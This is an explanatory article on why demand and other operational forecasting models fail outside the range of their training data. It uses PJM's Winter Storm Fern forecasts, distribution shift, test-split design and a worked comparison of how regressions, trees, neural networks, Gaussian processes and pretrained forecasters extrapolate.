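# How operational forecasting models fail outside the range of their training data

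## Operational forecasts and the range of their training data

An operational forecast is a prediction that an organisation produces on a schedule and routinely acts on. Grid operators forecast tomorrow's electricity demand to decide which power plants to start. Hospitals forecast admissions, retailers forecast sales, and banks forecast which borrowers will repay. Many of these forecasts come from a statistical or machine-learning model, which is a formula with adjustable numbers. Analysts fit those numbers to past cases, called the training data, so that the formula reproduces the recorded outcomes as closely as possible from inputs such as temperature and weekday. The fitted formula accepts any input in the right format. It returns a figure for a day colder than any in the training data just as it does for a mild day, and the two figures look alike. How much each figure can be trusted depends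 on what the training data covered, and coverage is hard to define.

### From past demand to a plant start

PJM Interconnection runs the power grid in all or part of 13 US states. On 27 January 2026, in the severe cold after Winter Storm Fern, PJM expected demand to peak at 144,400 megawatts (MW) the next day, as PA Environment Daily (2026) reported. The forecast was above PJM's winter record of 143,700 MW.

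A forecast like that starts with an archive of hourly demand, which the industry calls load, and of the weather in the same hours. PJM (2023) describes how its software combines the forecasts of three weather vendors into a weighted average, adds the day of the week and a holiday flag, and passes these inputs to a suite of models that cover ten zones. Some of the models are neural networks, which are flexible formulas with many coefficients. Others search the archive for days that resemble the coming one, and two more blend the results of the rest. Dispatchers choose among the models and correct the result by hand throughout their shift. According to *Load Forecasting Overview* (Anastasio, 2018), PJM's operators use two specially configured neural networks when temperatures are extreme or change fast, and a similar-day lookup on holidays.

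PJM has to publish the day-ahead forecast by 1 p.m. The forecast then feeds *unit commitment*, the choice of which plants to run. In textbook form, the operator solves

$$\min \sum_i \left( S_i s_i + N_i u_i + c_i g_i \right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i g_i = \hat{D},$$

where $u_i$ is 1 if plant $i$ runs, $s_i$ is 1 if it has to start first, and $g_i$ is its output. The costs are those of starting ($S_i$), of running at all ($N_i$) and of each further megawatt-hour ($c_i$), the same three parts that a plant's offer may contain under a draft of PJM's *Manual 11* (2019). Reserves and the physical limits of each plant come on top. The forecast $\hat{D}$ enters as though it were known demand, and the equation has no place for the difference between a figure that rests on a hundred similar days and one that rests on none. PJM's Day-Ahead Market, by contrast, clears on the load that buyers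 bid. The forecast still reaches it indirectly, since members often plan their bids with it, according to PJM's *Load Forecasting Supports Reliability and Efficiency*.

Some plants need 48 hours to start, according to *Winter Storm Fern* (Romero Luna, 2026), an analysis for PJM's independent market monitor, so the decision to commit them cannot wait for the day-ahead forecast. Before the storm weekend, PJM set a deadline of 9 a.m. on Friday 23 January for all the commitments it needed up to Tuesday morning. It used a forecast made the day before, which put Tuesday's peak at 147,347 MW. The highest load of the whole cold spell was 140,049 MW, on 29 January, according to PJM's *January Cold Weather Operations* (2026). The forecast for Tuesday was therefore at least 7,300 MW too high, and a later forecast for 28 January was at least 4,300 MW too high. But the average hourly error for the month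 was 1.73%, according to *System Operations Report* (Smith and Kimmel, 2026), which is within the 3% that PJM's forecasters aim for.

Most of this miss probably had causes other than extrapolation. PJM calls the 147,000 MW figure logical because, relative to the previous year's record day, it reflected about 2,000 MW of demand growth and another 2,000 MW for weather that the vendors expected to be 2°F colder. That implies roughly 1,000 MW per degree. Tuesday was 6°F warmer than forecast, so the wrong weather input alone would explain some 6,000 MW of the miss. Closed schools and offices may account for part of the rest. A demand model can therefore be badly wrong on a record day even when its fitted relation between weather and load remains accurate.

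### Unequal costs of too much and too little

If a forecast is too high, the utility commits generation it does not need, whereas a forecast that is too low may lead to a shortfall. *Reliable Grid Forecasting* (2026) points out that the usual error scores nonetheless penalise a 100 MW overestimate and a 100 MW underestimate equally.

*Application-Driven Learning* (2021) illustrates the difference with a small example. Demand is either 0 or 2 MWh, with equal probability. Generation costs $10 per MWh, each MWh of unmet demand costs $100, and surplus carries no additional penalty. The forecast with the smallest squared error is 1 MWh. Scheduling slightly more than that, 1.1 MWh, costs $11 when demand is 0 and $101 when demand is 2, or $56 on average. Scheduling 2 MWh always costs $20. In general, each additional scheduled MWh costs $10 and saves $100 whenever demand would have exceeded the schedule,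 so adding more lowers the average cost until demand exceeds the schedule only one time in ten.

An operator with costs like these needs to know the upper end of the range of possible demand more than its middle, and past cases are scarcest at the upper end. *Application-Driven Learning* adds that some operators deliberately bias their forecasts for this reason. Researchers have also tried to build the asymmetry into model fitting. *Cost-Oriented Load Forecasting* (2021) cites earlier work that used simulations of day-ahead unit commitment to design an unequal penalty for forecast errors.

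Operating cautiously also costs money. During Fern, PJM tried to save oil by asking owners of oil-fired turbines with little fuel left to hold them back for emergencies, which took about 5,000 MW out of normal use. Romero Luna puts *uplift*, the payments that cover generators' costs when market prices do not, at $805 million for the ten days from 24 January. That sum also reflects uncertain gas supply and plants that cannot start reliably in the cold. Romero Luna does not divide it by cause, so the share due to the high forecasts is unknown.

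### Unfamiliar values and unfamiliar combinations

If a model's only input is temperature and its training data run from 0°F to 95°F, a prediction at 60°F is *interpolation* and a prediction at −10°F is *extrapolation*.

With two or more inputs, a day can fall outside the training data even when each input is within its own range. Suppose a model uses temperature and a holiday flag, and its training data include many days near 0°F and many holidays, but all the holidays were mild. A holiday at 0°F would pass any check that tests each input separately, but the data don't show what happens to demand when heaters run flat out and offices are empty. PJM faced this combination of cold and holiday when Winter Storm Elliott struck over the Christmas weekend of 2022. Anastasio's guide recommends one kind of model for extreme temperatures and another for holidays, but has no entry for holidays with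 extreme temperatures. Some holidays have few past examples at any temperature. Anastasio said in PJM's *Daily Load Forecasts Show Larger Grid Picture* that Thanksgiving "is like no other day of the year", and ten years of data contain only ten Thanksgivings.

Values that are each within the range of the training data can also form a new combination over time. No hour during Fern broke the winter record, but the average load over ten days, 125,573 MW, was 5.6% above that of any earlier ten-day period. PJM's *Cold Weather Operations* (2026) lists modelling load in the "first cold weather event" among the challenges of December 2025. That cold would have been ordinary in January, and the difficulty was presumably that it followed months without cold weather.

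The *training range* is the region of input values, and combinations of those values, that the training data cover. Extrapolation is prediction for inputs outside that region.

### The convex hull

Geometry has an exact candidate for the edge of this region. The *convex hull* of a set of points is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all; for points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched round them. Formally it consists of every weighted average of the training points $x_1, \dots, x_N$:

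$$\text{Hull}(X) = \left\{ \sum_i \lambda_i x_i \; : \; \lambda_i \ge 0, \; \sum_i \lambda_i = 1 \right\}.$$

A new point counts as extrapolation if it lies outside the hull and as interpolation otherwise. This definition correctly classes the cold holiday as extrapolation. A weighted average of past days has a holiday flag of 1 only if all the weight is on holidays, and since the past holidays were all mild, their average is mild too.

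The convex hull stops being a useful definition of the training range when a model has many inputs. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that with more than about 100 inputs a new point almost never lies inside the hull, even when it comes from the same source as the training data. They start from a theorem on points spread evenly through a ball in $d$ dimensions. With fewer than $2^{d/2}/d$ training points, the chance that a new one falls inside the hull tends to zero as $d$ grows. For 100 inputs that threshold is about 11 trillion examples, while ten years of hourly records contain fewer than 90,000.

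This is because in many dimensions nearly all of a region's volume lies close to its edge, a point that *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) also makes. The outermost 5% of a disc's radius covers about 10% of its area, while the same outer layer of a 100-dimensional ball holds over 99% of its volume.

Real data behave similarly. Balestriero and colleagues reduced each picture in three standard image collections to 10, 20 or 30 numbers. With 10 numbers, between 81% and 95% of the test images lay inside the hull of the training images. The share fell to between 12% and 52% with 20 numbers, and to between 0% and 22% with 30. A demand model that takes 24 hourly temperatures and yesterday's 24 hourly loads has 48 inputs, even without humidity.

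If nearly every new case lies outside the hull, including the many that models predict well, then being outside it cannot serve as a warning. Balestriero and colleagues draw roughly this conclusion and call for geometrical definitions that track performance better. A case can also lie inside the hull without resembling any of the training data. If an archive held only days below 20°F and days above 80°F, 50°F would be inside its hull, but the archive would have no similar day to support the prediction.

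Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts the geometric result but disputes its interpretation. Images contain thousands of pixels, but a few numbers may be enough to capture the differences that matter to a classifier. He compressed the 128 internal values from which a trained network makes its final decision and found that eight numbers, sometimes four, preserved the network's accuracy. In that smaller space, most test images lay inside the hull. With 16 numbers, about half did, which allowed a direct comparison: distance to the nearest training image predicted errors far better than hull membership. Images close to a training example tended to be classified correctly even when they lay outside the hull, and errors were more common among images inside the hull but far from any example.

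Both papers study image classifiers on test images from the same source as the training images, so neither measures how a freeze affects a demand forecast. Bonnasse-Gahot's result still suggests a more useful definition of "cover", in which training data cover a new case if enough past cases are close to it in the variables that affect the outcome. Under this definition, the training range has no sharp boundary, and someone has to decide how many degrees of temperature count as much as a public holiday. Any test for unfamiliar inputs requires a decision of this kind.

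A model can still forecast well outside the range of its training data. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026) explain in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* that data carry no information about regions where there are none, so any guarantee there has to come from assumptions, and flexible models such as neural networks make almost none. But Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026) prove in *Into the Danger Zone* that for certain extremely smooth functions, of a kind common in physics and engineering equations, a fitted model's error keeps shrinking with more data, even on a region wider than the one that supplied the data. Electricity demand is not guaranteed to be this smooth, since heaters reach full output and offices shut. The proof also assumes that the same function applies inside and outside the range of the data.

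### Three kinds of distribution shift

That last assumption can fail even when no input looks unusual. *Distribution shift* is any difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on. The joint distribution of the inputs $X$ and the outcome $Y$ is $P(X, Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X)$, and either factor can change between the training data, with probabilities $P_S$, and the data in use, with probabilities $P_T$.

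Under *covariate shift* the inputs change and the relation stays put:

$$P_S(X) \neq P_T(X), \qquad P_S(Y \mid X) = P_T(Y \mid X).$$

A café that predicts its hot drink sales from the temperature experiences covariate shift in an unusually cold month. Cold days are more common than before, but customers still buy as many hot drinks at any given temperature.

*Conditional shift*, also called concept drift, is a change in the relation itself:

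$$P_S(Y \mid X) \neq P_T(Y \mid X).$$

A rival opens next door, and the same temperature now brings in fewer customers.

A change in the *base rate* is a change in how common each outcome is, while cases with a given outcome look the same as before:

$$P_S(Y) \neq P_T(Y), \qquad P_S(X \mid Y) = P_T(X \mid Y).$$

Suppose that 80% of patients with flu have a cough, and 20% of other patients do. When 5% of the patients in a waiting room have flu, about 17% of those with a cough have it. In an epidemic, when 30% of the patients have flu, that figure rises to about 63%. The relation between input and outcome has changed, so this is strictly a form of conditional shift, but it is a mild one because correcting it takes only one new number, the current share of patients with flu.

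The right label depends on the inputs a model receives. In PJM's region, schools announce closures between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., hours after the 1 p.m. forecast deadline and shortly before the morning peak. For a model without closure data, a closure is a conditional shift, because the same cold weekday now comes with a different load. If the model received a reliable closure flag in time, the same morning would be an unusual combination of inputs. The difference matters in practice because an analyst can spot unusual inputs before the forecast goes out, but can detect a changed relation between inputs and load only once the actual load is known.

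### Five routes out of the training range

1. New extremes carry an input past its recorded limits, as when a heatwave exceeds every temperature in the archive.
2. New combinations join values that are familiar separately, such as severe cold and a public holiday.
3. Changed behaviour gives old inputs new consequences, as remote work does by making winter closures more common.
4. Changed upstream data alter what an input measures, for instance when a weather vendor revises its own model.
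5. Decisions alter the data that the model later receives, as when an operator pays customers to cut demand at a forecast peak and the archive records only the reduced demand.

On 25 January 2026, PJM called on customers in three zones to reduce load because of a local transmission limit. Unless analysts add the reduction back, the record for that afternoon understates what people would have used at that temperature, and a model later trained on it will have the same error.

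### What a random test split can measure

Developers normally judge a model on cases that they kept out of the fitting. The most common procedure shuffles the archive, fits the model on perhaps 80% of the rows and measures its error on the other 20%. This guards well against a model that has merely memorised its training rows, but it offers almost no evidence about new extremes. A test row is hotter than every training row only if it belongs to an unbroken run of test rows at the top of the archive's temperature ranking. With an 80/20 split, the expected length of that run is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25 rows, however large the archive. Hourly data weaken the test further, because a test row for 3 p.m. usually has the 2 p.m. and 4 p.m. rows from the same day in the training set. With many inputs, most test rows will lie outside the convex hull of the training data, as Balestriero and colleagues showed,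 but they still have close neighbours among the training rows.

Reweighting the test rows does not get round this. Let $\ell$ be the error on one case. A random split estimates its average under the training distribution, $E_S[\ell]$, while the organisation needs $E_T[\ell]$, the average in use. Under covariate shift the two are linked:

$$E_T[\ell] = E_S[\,w(X)\,\ell\,], \qquad w(x) = \frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}.$$

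If cold days will be twice as common as they were, each cold day in the test set counts double. But where the training distribution has no cases, $p_S(x)$ is zero, and the test set has no rows to weight.

Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, tested 12 methods that produce *prediction intervals* on seven engineering datasets, including concrete strength and power plant output. A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability, here 95%. They tested each method first on a random split, then on data skewed towards one end of a physical variable, and finally on data beyond the training range or from a new regime, such as an engine fault absent from the training data. On the random split, the methods that set interval width from errors on held-out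 cases captured at least 94.6% of outcomes on every dataset. In the final test, average capture fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always return an interval. None of the datasets covers electricity demand, so the size of the drop may not carry over to a grid operator.

The same study also has a result relevant to how organisations choose their models. When Lawal and colleagues tuned on held-out training data, gains on that data correlated with gains on the random split and under the milder shift. In the hardest test the correlation was 0.04, so the held-out score gave practically no guidance on whether tuning would help there.

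Developers can do better by splitting the data along the variable that worries them, for example by fitting on every day above 10°F and testing on the colder ones. This provides evidence of how the model performs a limited distance beyond its fitting range in one direction. It cannot test the model on a cold holiday if the archive does not contain one.

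## What each type of model predicts beyond its data

Outside the training range, no recorded outcome constrains a forecast, so it depends on the form of the model and on settings that the developer may have chosen for other reasons. Engelke and colleagues call the behaviour of flexible models in such regions arbitrary. It is arbitrary in the sense that it may have nothing to do with the truth, but for common types of model an analyst can often work out in advance how the forecast will behave, and this differs widely between types.

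An invented power system makes them easy to compare. Its load in gigawatts (GW) depends only on the temperature $T$ in °C:

$$L(T) = 30 + 0.6\,\max(0,\, 15 - T) + 0.5\,\max(0,\, -10 - T).$$

Load is 30 GW on any day at 15 °C or above. Each degree below 15 °C adds 0.6 GW of heating, and each degree below −10 °C adds another 0.5 GW, say because backup electric heaters switch on. The training data cover −10 to 35 °C evenly and without noise, and their highest load is 45 GW, at −10 °C. Tomorrow will be −20 °C, so the true load will be 30 + 21 + 5 = 56 GW. The backup heaters never ran in the training data, so no model can learn about them from those data alone.

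### Straight lines and polynomials

Linear regression fits one weight to each input and applies it everywhere. Fitted to temperature alone, it gives a load of roughly 38.5 − 0.35$T$ GW, or 45.5 GW at −20 °C. The slope is a compromise between the heating days and the flat stretch above 15 °C, so the line is already 3 GW too low at −10 °C.

Analysts can avoid that compromise by replacing temperature with *heating degrees*, the number of degrees below 15 °C. The regression then fits the training data exactly and, by continuing the same pattern, forecasts 30 + 0.6 × 35 = 51 GW. This is 5 GW too low because it leaves out the backup heating.

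Polynomial regression adds powers of the temperature, such as $T^2$ and $T^3$, so that the curve can bend. Far from the data, the term with the highest power dominates, and the curve rises or falls steeply depending on that term's sign. At −20 °C, a least-squares quadratic forecasts 56.4 GW, a cubic 52.9 GW and a quartic 39.8 GW. The quartic's highest power has a negative coefficient, so below about −12 °C its forecast load falls as the temperature drops. The quadratic is almost exactly right, but only by luck. If the system had no backup heaters, the training data and the fitted curve would be the same, so the quadratic would still forecast 56.4 GW, but the true load would be 51 GW.

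### Trees and nearest neighbours

A regression tree sorts the training cases with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the temperature is below −8 °C. Each final group is a *leaf*, and the forecast for a new case is the average outcome in its leaf. Suppose the coldest leaf holds the days from −10 to −8 °C, when load averaged 44.4 GW. Days at −20 °C and −40 °C would also fall into that leaf, so the tree would forecast 44.4 GW for both. Because each forecast is an average of recorded loads, it can never exceed the highest recorded load, 45 GW. The same limit applies to a random forest, which averages the forecasts of many trees.

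Boosted trees, the type behind popular software such as LightGBM and CatBoost, add up many small trees, each of which corrects the errors left by the trees before it. If $h_m$ is the $m$-th tree and $\eta$ a small step size, the forecast is

$$F(x) = F_0 + \eta \sum_{m} h_m(x).$$

Every $h_m$ is constant below its lowest temperature split, so below all these splits the forecast stays flat if only the temperature keeps falling. With several inputs, the forecast can still go somewhat beyond the recorded loads, because it is a sum of corrections rather than an average of those loads. Similarly, if the calendar year is an input and demand grows by 2% a year, the model makes the same forecast for next year as for the last year in the archive, other inputs being equal, and the forecast falls behind until someone refits the model.

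For new combinations of familiar values, a tree's prediction depends on the order of its splits. Suppose that holidays lower load by 3 GW and that every past holiday was at 10 °C or warmer. On a holiday at −10 °C, the true load is 42 GW. A tree that splits on temperature first has no holidays in its coldest leaf, so it predicts 44.4 GW, the figure for a working day. A tree that splits on the holiday flag first groups the day with the coldest past holidays. If those were between 10 and 12 °C, it predicts 29.4 GW. Linear regression on heating degrees and the holiday flag correctly predicts 42 GW, but only because it assumes that the two effects add up. If holidays lowered load by a different amount in severe cold, the regression would be wrong too.

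Nearest-neighbour methods find the past cases closest to the new one and average their outcomes. At −20 °C the closest day is the one at −10 °C, which gives 45 GW, and averaging over the coldest two degrees gives 44.4 GW, the same as the tree. Unless someone adjusts the result, a similar-day lookup like PJM's cannot forecast a record either. Blending the models only partly corrects this, since an equal blend of 44.4 and 51 GW is 47.7 GW, which is still more than 8 GW too low.

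### Neural networks

Most modern neural networks consist of units that each compute a weighted sum of their inputs and pass it through a simple function called the *activation*. A common activation is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs $\max(0, z)$ for a weighted sum $z$. The output of a ReLU network is therefore made up of straight pieces, and it continues in a straight line beyond its last bend.

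The invented load formula is itself a small ReLU network, with one unit for ordinary heating and one for the backup heaters. On heating days the unit $\max(0, 15 - T)$ is active, so training can find its weight of 0.6. The unit $\max(0, -10 - T)$ outputs zero for every training case. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, changes each weight in the direction that reduces the error on the training data. Changing this unit's weight has no effect on that error, so the weight keeps its random starting value. If that value is 0.5, the forecast at −20 °C is 56 GW, while 0 gives 51 GW and −0.5 gives 46 GW. Real networks have many such units, whose random contributions partly cancel, and developers often add a penalty that shrinks unused weights, so a forecast near 51 GW is more likely than this range suggests. Two copies of a network trained from different random starts can still give different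 forecasts below −10 °C.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, worked out the general pattern. They proved a theorem about a two-layer ReLU network under idealised conditions: the network is infinitely wide, and training proceeds in infinitely small steps. Start at the origin, where all inputs are zero, and move away in a direction $v$. After a distance $t$, a further step of size $h$ changes the forecast $f$ by

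$$f\big((t+h)\,v\big) - f(t\,v) \;\to\; \beta_v\, h \quad \text{as } t \to \infty,$$

where the slope $\beta_v$ depends on the training data and on the direction. The gap between the actual slope and $\beta_v$ shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. Developers usually rescale inputs so that the average training day sits at the origin. Moving outwards then means exaggerating everything that distinguishes a day from the average, for example making a cold and windy day colder and windier at once.

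Any ReLU network has a finite number of straight pieces, so its output must eventually become straight. Xu and colleagues found that this happens almost as soon as inputs fall outside the training range. They trained ordinary networks of various depths and widths on curved functions and fitted straight lines to the predictions outside that range. The lines always explained more than 99% of the variation. As a result, the networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

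ReLU networks did well on linear functions, but only when the training data covered every direction from the origin. Errors were much larger when one input was constant in the training data, or when some inputs took values on only one side of zero. Xu and colleagues relate this to data sets that lack certain combinations, such as a collection of pictures in which camels appear only in deserts. A demand archive without cold holidays has the same kind of gap. Even if load were a linear function of temperature and the holiday flag, a ReLU network could still mispredict load on a cold holiday, whereas linear regression needs only enough variation in each input to recover the function.

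Some networks use activations that level off. The hyperbolic tangent, or tanh, approaches 1 for large inputs and −1 for very negative ones, so a network whose last hidden layer consists of tanh units has a maximum and a minimum output. Suppose its curve leaves the training range at 45 GW with the correct slope of 0.6 GW per degree, then follows a tanh curve that can rise by at most another $A$ GW. At −20 °C the forecast is $45 + A \tanh(6/A)$, which is 47.9 GW if $A$ is 3 and 50.4 GW if $A$ is 10. Load in the training data never levels off in the cold, so the data hardly constrain the height of the plateau. Xu and colleagues found that tanh networks extrapolated well when the true function was itself a tanh curve and the training range was wide enough, but poorly on the other functions they tried.

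Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, describe a different pattern in networks with many inputs. As test cases became less like the training data, predictions often drifted towards a single value, close to the best constant prediction that ignores the inputs. With squared error, that constant is the average training outcome, which is 34.2 GW in the invented system. The pattern held across eight datasets of images and text. Kang and colleagues trace it to the later layers, where unfamiliar cases produced weaker internal signals, so the output depended mostly on the constants that each layer adds.

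The two findings concern different kinds of unfamiliar input. Xu and colleagues studied inputs that grow ever larger. Kang and colleagues rotated pictures, added noise to them or replaced photographs with sketches, so that familiar patterns faded. A load model with a handful of inputs, one of which goes beyond its historical range, is closer to the first case. A network that reads whole weather maps may be closer to the second, though neither study tested forecasts of demand or weather. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, including inputs deliberately altered to mislead a network, and say they cannot yet tell exactly when the drift will occur. They regard the constant as a cautious answer, which makes sense for an image classifier that may decline to classify, but the average load is about the least cautious forecast a grid operator could use in a freeze.

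### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process drifts back towards an average by design. The developer specifies a *prior mean*, the forecast in the absence of data, and a *length scale*, which sets how far the influence of each training case reaches. With a single training case at temperature $T_1$ and load $L_1$, a prior mean $m$ and a length scale $\ell$, the usual bell-shaped weighting gives

$$\hat{L}(T) = m + e^{-(T - T_1)^2 / (2\ell^2)}\,(L_1 - m).$$

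If the model is fitted only to the case at the edge of the training range, 45 GW at −10 °C, with a prior mean of 36 GW and a length scale of 5 °C, its forecast at −15 °C is 41.5 GW. At −20 °C, two length scales from the edge, the exponential factor is $e^{-2} \approx 0.135$ and the forecast is $36 + 0.135 \times 9 \approx 37.2$ GW, so forecast demand falls as the weather gets colder. With the full training set, the forecast would at first keep rising beyond the edge, because neighbouring cases also determine its slope there, but further out it would still return to 36 GW.

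Gaussian processes also return a standard deviation, which at −20 °C has grown to 99% of the value it would have with no data. This shows that the case is far from the data, but the size of the standard deviation depends on the developer's settings. The forecast depends just as much on those settings. With a length scale of 20 °C, it would be 43.9 GW. If the developer used the heating-degree line as the prior mean instead of a constant, the forecast would return to that line and be 51 GW.

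### The forecasts for −20 °C side by side

| Model | Forecast (GW) | Error (GW) | Within the recorded loads of 30 to 45 GW? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 56.4 | +0.4 | No |
| Cubic | 52.9 | −3.1 | No |
| Heating-degree line, or a ReLU network that continues it | 51.0 | −5.0 | No |
| Tanh network with 3 to 10 GW of headroom | 47.9 to 50.4 | −8.1 to −5.6 | No |
| Straight line in temperature | 45.5 | −10.5 | No |
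| Single nearest neighbour | 45.0 | −11.0 | Yes |
| Tree | 44.4 | −11.6 | Yes |
| Quartic | 39.8 | −16.2 | Yes |
| Gaussian process, one training case | 37.2 | −18.8 | Yes |
| Network that has drifted to the average | 34.2 | −21.8 | Yes |

The five forecasts within the range of recorded loads are all at least 11 GW too low. They also attract the least attention, because each matches the load of some ordinary day. For instance, the system needs 37.2 GW at 3 °C. A rule that flagged any forecast above the highest recorded load would miss these five and flag the more accurate ones. This ranking depends on demand continuing to rise as the temperature falls, as it does in this example. If heaters instead reached full output at −10 °C and load levelled off at 45 GW, the tree would be nearly right and the quadratic would be more than 11 GW too high.

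### Recent values as inputs

So far the only input has been the weather. Operational models usually also receive *lagged* values, which are recent values of the series they forecast, such as yesterday's load. Lagged values reflect conditions that the other inputs miss. If the backup heaters came on yesterday, yesterday's load already includes their demand.

How much that helps depends again on the type of model. For a tree, a lagged load of 50 GW is just another value beyond its last split, and it leads to the same leaf as 45 GW. A simple *autoregressive* model forecasts that a fixed share $\varphi$ of today's departure from the average $\mu$ will persist until tomorrow. To look further ahead, it feeds each forecast back in as an input, and $h$ days from today the forecast is

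$$\hat{y}_{t+h} = \mu + \varphi^{h}\,(y_t - \mu).$$

With an average of 36 GW and $\varphi = 0.8$, a load of 50 GW today gives a forecast of 40.6 GW for five days from now, regardless of the weather. If $\varphi$ is 1, the forecast stays at 50 GW, and if $\varphi$ is above 1, the forecast grows without limit.

*Differencing* is a common way to let a model forecast loads outside the range of its training data. The analyst trains it to predict the change from one day to the next and adds that change to the last recorded load. Suppose yesterday was −15 °C, with a load of 50.5 GW. If a drop of 5 °C added 3 GW on past winter days, the forecast for −20 °C is 53.5 GW. A tree can produce this figure if the archive contains drops of that size. The forecast is still 2.5 GW too low, because the model applies the old slope and misses the extra backup heating over those 5 °C.

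Differencing helps less on the first day of a freeze, because the drop in temperature may itself be larger than any in the training data. Suppose demand was 43.8 GW yesterday at −8 °C, and today the temperature falls 12 °C to −20 °C. If the training data include winter drops that large, a tree forecasts 51 GW. If the largest was 8 °C, the tree predicts an increase of only 4.8 GW and forecasts 48.6 GW.

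The choice of differencing, scaling and lags affects tree models enough that comparisons have to allow for it. In *Chronos-2*, Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026) tested their forecaster against boosted trees on 100 tasks. They tuned all three settings for the trees separately on each task, and retrained the trees for every evaluation period so that the models could keep up with changes in the data.

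### Rescaled series

Many forecasters rescale each series before passing it to the model. They subtract the average of a recent stretch of the series, called the context window, and divide by that window's standard deviation. The model predicts in these scaled units, and the result is then converted back. Multiplying a whole series by a constant leaves the scaled values unchanged, and *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) explains that *scale-invariant* training relies on this property. A town with a load of 50 MW and a country with a load of 50 GW can therefore give the model identical inputs. A series that has settled at a new level also stops being unfamiliar to the model once the window contains only values from that level.

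Even after scaling, a sudden extreme is still rare in the model's training data, so scaling doesn't settle how the model will respond to it. How extreme the scaled value is depends on the window. Over the full range of the invented training data, load has an average of 34.2 GW and a standard deviation of 4.9 GW, so 56 GW is 4.4 standard deviations above average. If the window holds only two steady weeks with an average of 39 GW and a standard deviation of 1.5 GW, the same 56 GW is more than 11 standard deviations above average.

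### Pretrained forecasters

*Pretrained* time series models take this approach furthest. Developers train them once on a large collection of series from many fields, and users apply them to new series without refitting. Such a model's training range consists of the pretraining collection and the context window supplied with each request.

Chronos (Ansari, Stella and colleagues, 2024), from researchers at Amazon, borrows its design from language models. It divides each series by $s$, the average absolute value in the context window, and sorts the scaled values into 4,094 bins between −15 and +15. It predicts the next bin much as a language model predicts the next word, then feeds that bin back in and predicts another. Its output can therefore never go beyond $15s$ in either direction.

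This ceiling hardly matters for national electricity demand. When the average load is 34.2 GW, the ceiling is above 500 GW and the bins are about 0.25 GW apart. The ceiling matters for series that are mostly zero. If a spare part sells 100 units on one day in 50 and none on the others, its average is 2 units a day, so the model cannot forecast more than 30. Ansari and colleagues demonstrate the effect on series with a spike of height 1 at regular intervals. The model can represent spikes that come every 10 steps, where the ceiling is 1.5, but not spikes that come every 20 steps, where the ceiling is 0.75.

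The Chronos paper also reports weaknesses unrelated to the ceiling. The model continued a straight trend correctly but struggled with exponential growth, perhaps because few of its training series grew that way. On a classic dataset of monthly airline passenger numbers, its central forecast flattened out with 120 months of context and followed the trend more closely with 144. These are individual examples, so they don't show how often such failures occur.

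The successors, Chronos-Bolt and Chronos-2, dropped the bins. Both directly predict *quantiles*, values that the outcome should stay below with a stated probability. Chronos-2 gives 21 of them, from 1% to 99%. It scales each series by its average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, applies the inverse hyperbolic sine, a function that compresses large values much as a logarithm does, and reverses both steps at the end:

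$$\hat{y} = \mu + \sigma \sinh(\hat{z}).$$

This formula has no fixed upper limit. To forecast a value 11.3 standard deviations above average, the network only has to output $\hat{z} = 3.1$. But converting $\hat{z}$ back to gigawatts magnifies errors far from the average. With the standard deviation of 1.5 GW from the two steady weeks, an error of 0.1 in $\hat{z}$ changes the forecast by about 0.15 GW near the average but by about 1.7 GW at 56 GW. The new design makes extreme outputs possible, but the model's training still determines whether it produces them at the right time.

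Chronos-2 also accepts inputs with known future values, such as a temperature forecast. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2025), the first report on the model, compared ten pretrained forecasters, six of which could not take such inputs. A model limited to past loads cannot anticipate a freeze that begins tomorrow. Chronos-2 can take a forecast of −20 °C, but it has to infer how load responds to temperature from the context window and from patterns learned in pretraining. If no day in the window was colder than −10 °C, it has no more information about the backup heaters than the other models do.

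The length of the window is also a practical limit. Chronos-2 accepts up to 8,192 past values. In hourly data that is 341 days, so the window for a mid-January forecast starts in early February of the previous year and misses all of the previous January. The original Chronos accepted 512 values, or about three weeks of hourly data. For hourly series with a yearly cycle, the 2026 paper recommends training the model further with a longer window or switching to coarser data.

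Chronos-2 reduced the error of point forecasts by an average of 35.5% across the 100 tasks, relative to repeating the last season's values, compared with 23.7% for CatBoost, the best of the boosted trees. These averages don't isolate forecasts beyond anything in a series' own history, so a model could rank first without being good at them.

### A test with shifted frequencies

*TimeSynth* (Haque, Goudar et al., 2026) directly tested extrapolation in time series, using artificial signals with controllable properties. All the signals oscillate, with shapes derived from recordings of human pulse and heartbeat. Of the three families of signals, one has a gradual trend and the other two vary in timing in a regular way. Each family has 70 signals for training, 10 for validation and 20 for testing, and each signal lasts 300 seconds with 10 values per second. Twelve models, three linear and nine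 neural networks of various designs, received 50 values at a time and predicted the next 100.

They then changed the frequency of the test signals. In the family with a trend, training frequencies ran from 0.85 to 1.10 cycles per second, and the test signals came from two lower bands, reaching down to 0.35, and two higher bands, reaching up to 1.60. The other families had training frequencies from 0.68 to 1.41 and test frequencies from 0 to 2.88. Changing the frequency mainly changes how successive values are related, so each value can look normal even when the sequence is new.

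At the original frequencies, the best network, a convolutional model called MICN-Mean, had an average absolute error of 0.011, while the linear models ranged from 0.079 to 0.089. One network, Autoformer, did no better than the linear models. Haque and colleagues report the results for shifted frequencies only as plots. Errors in the predicted frequency generally grew with distance from the training range. The networks did somewhat better than the linear models at nearby frequencies but became erratic at distant ones, where some predictions drifted far out of step with the signal.

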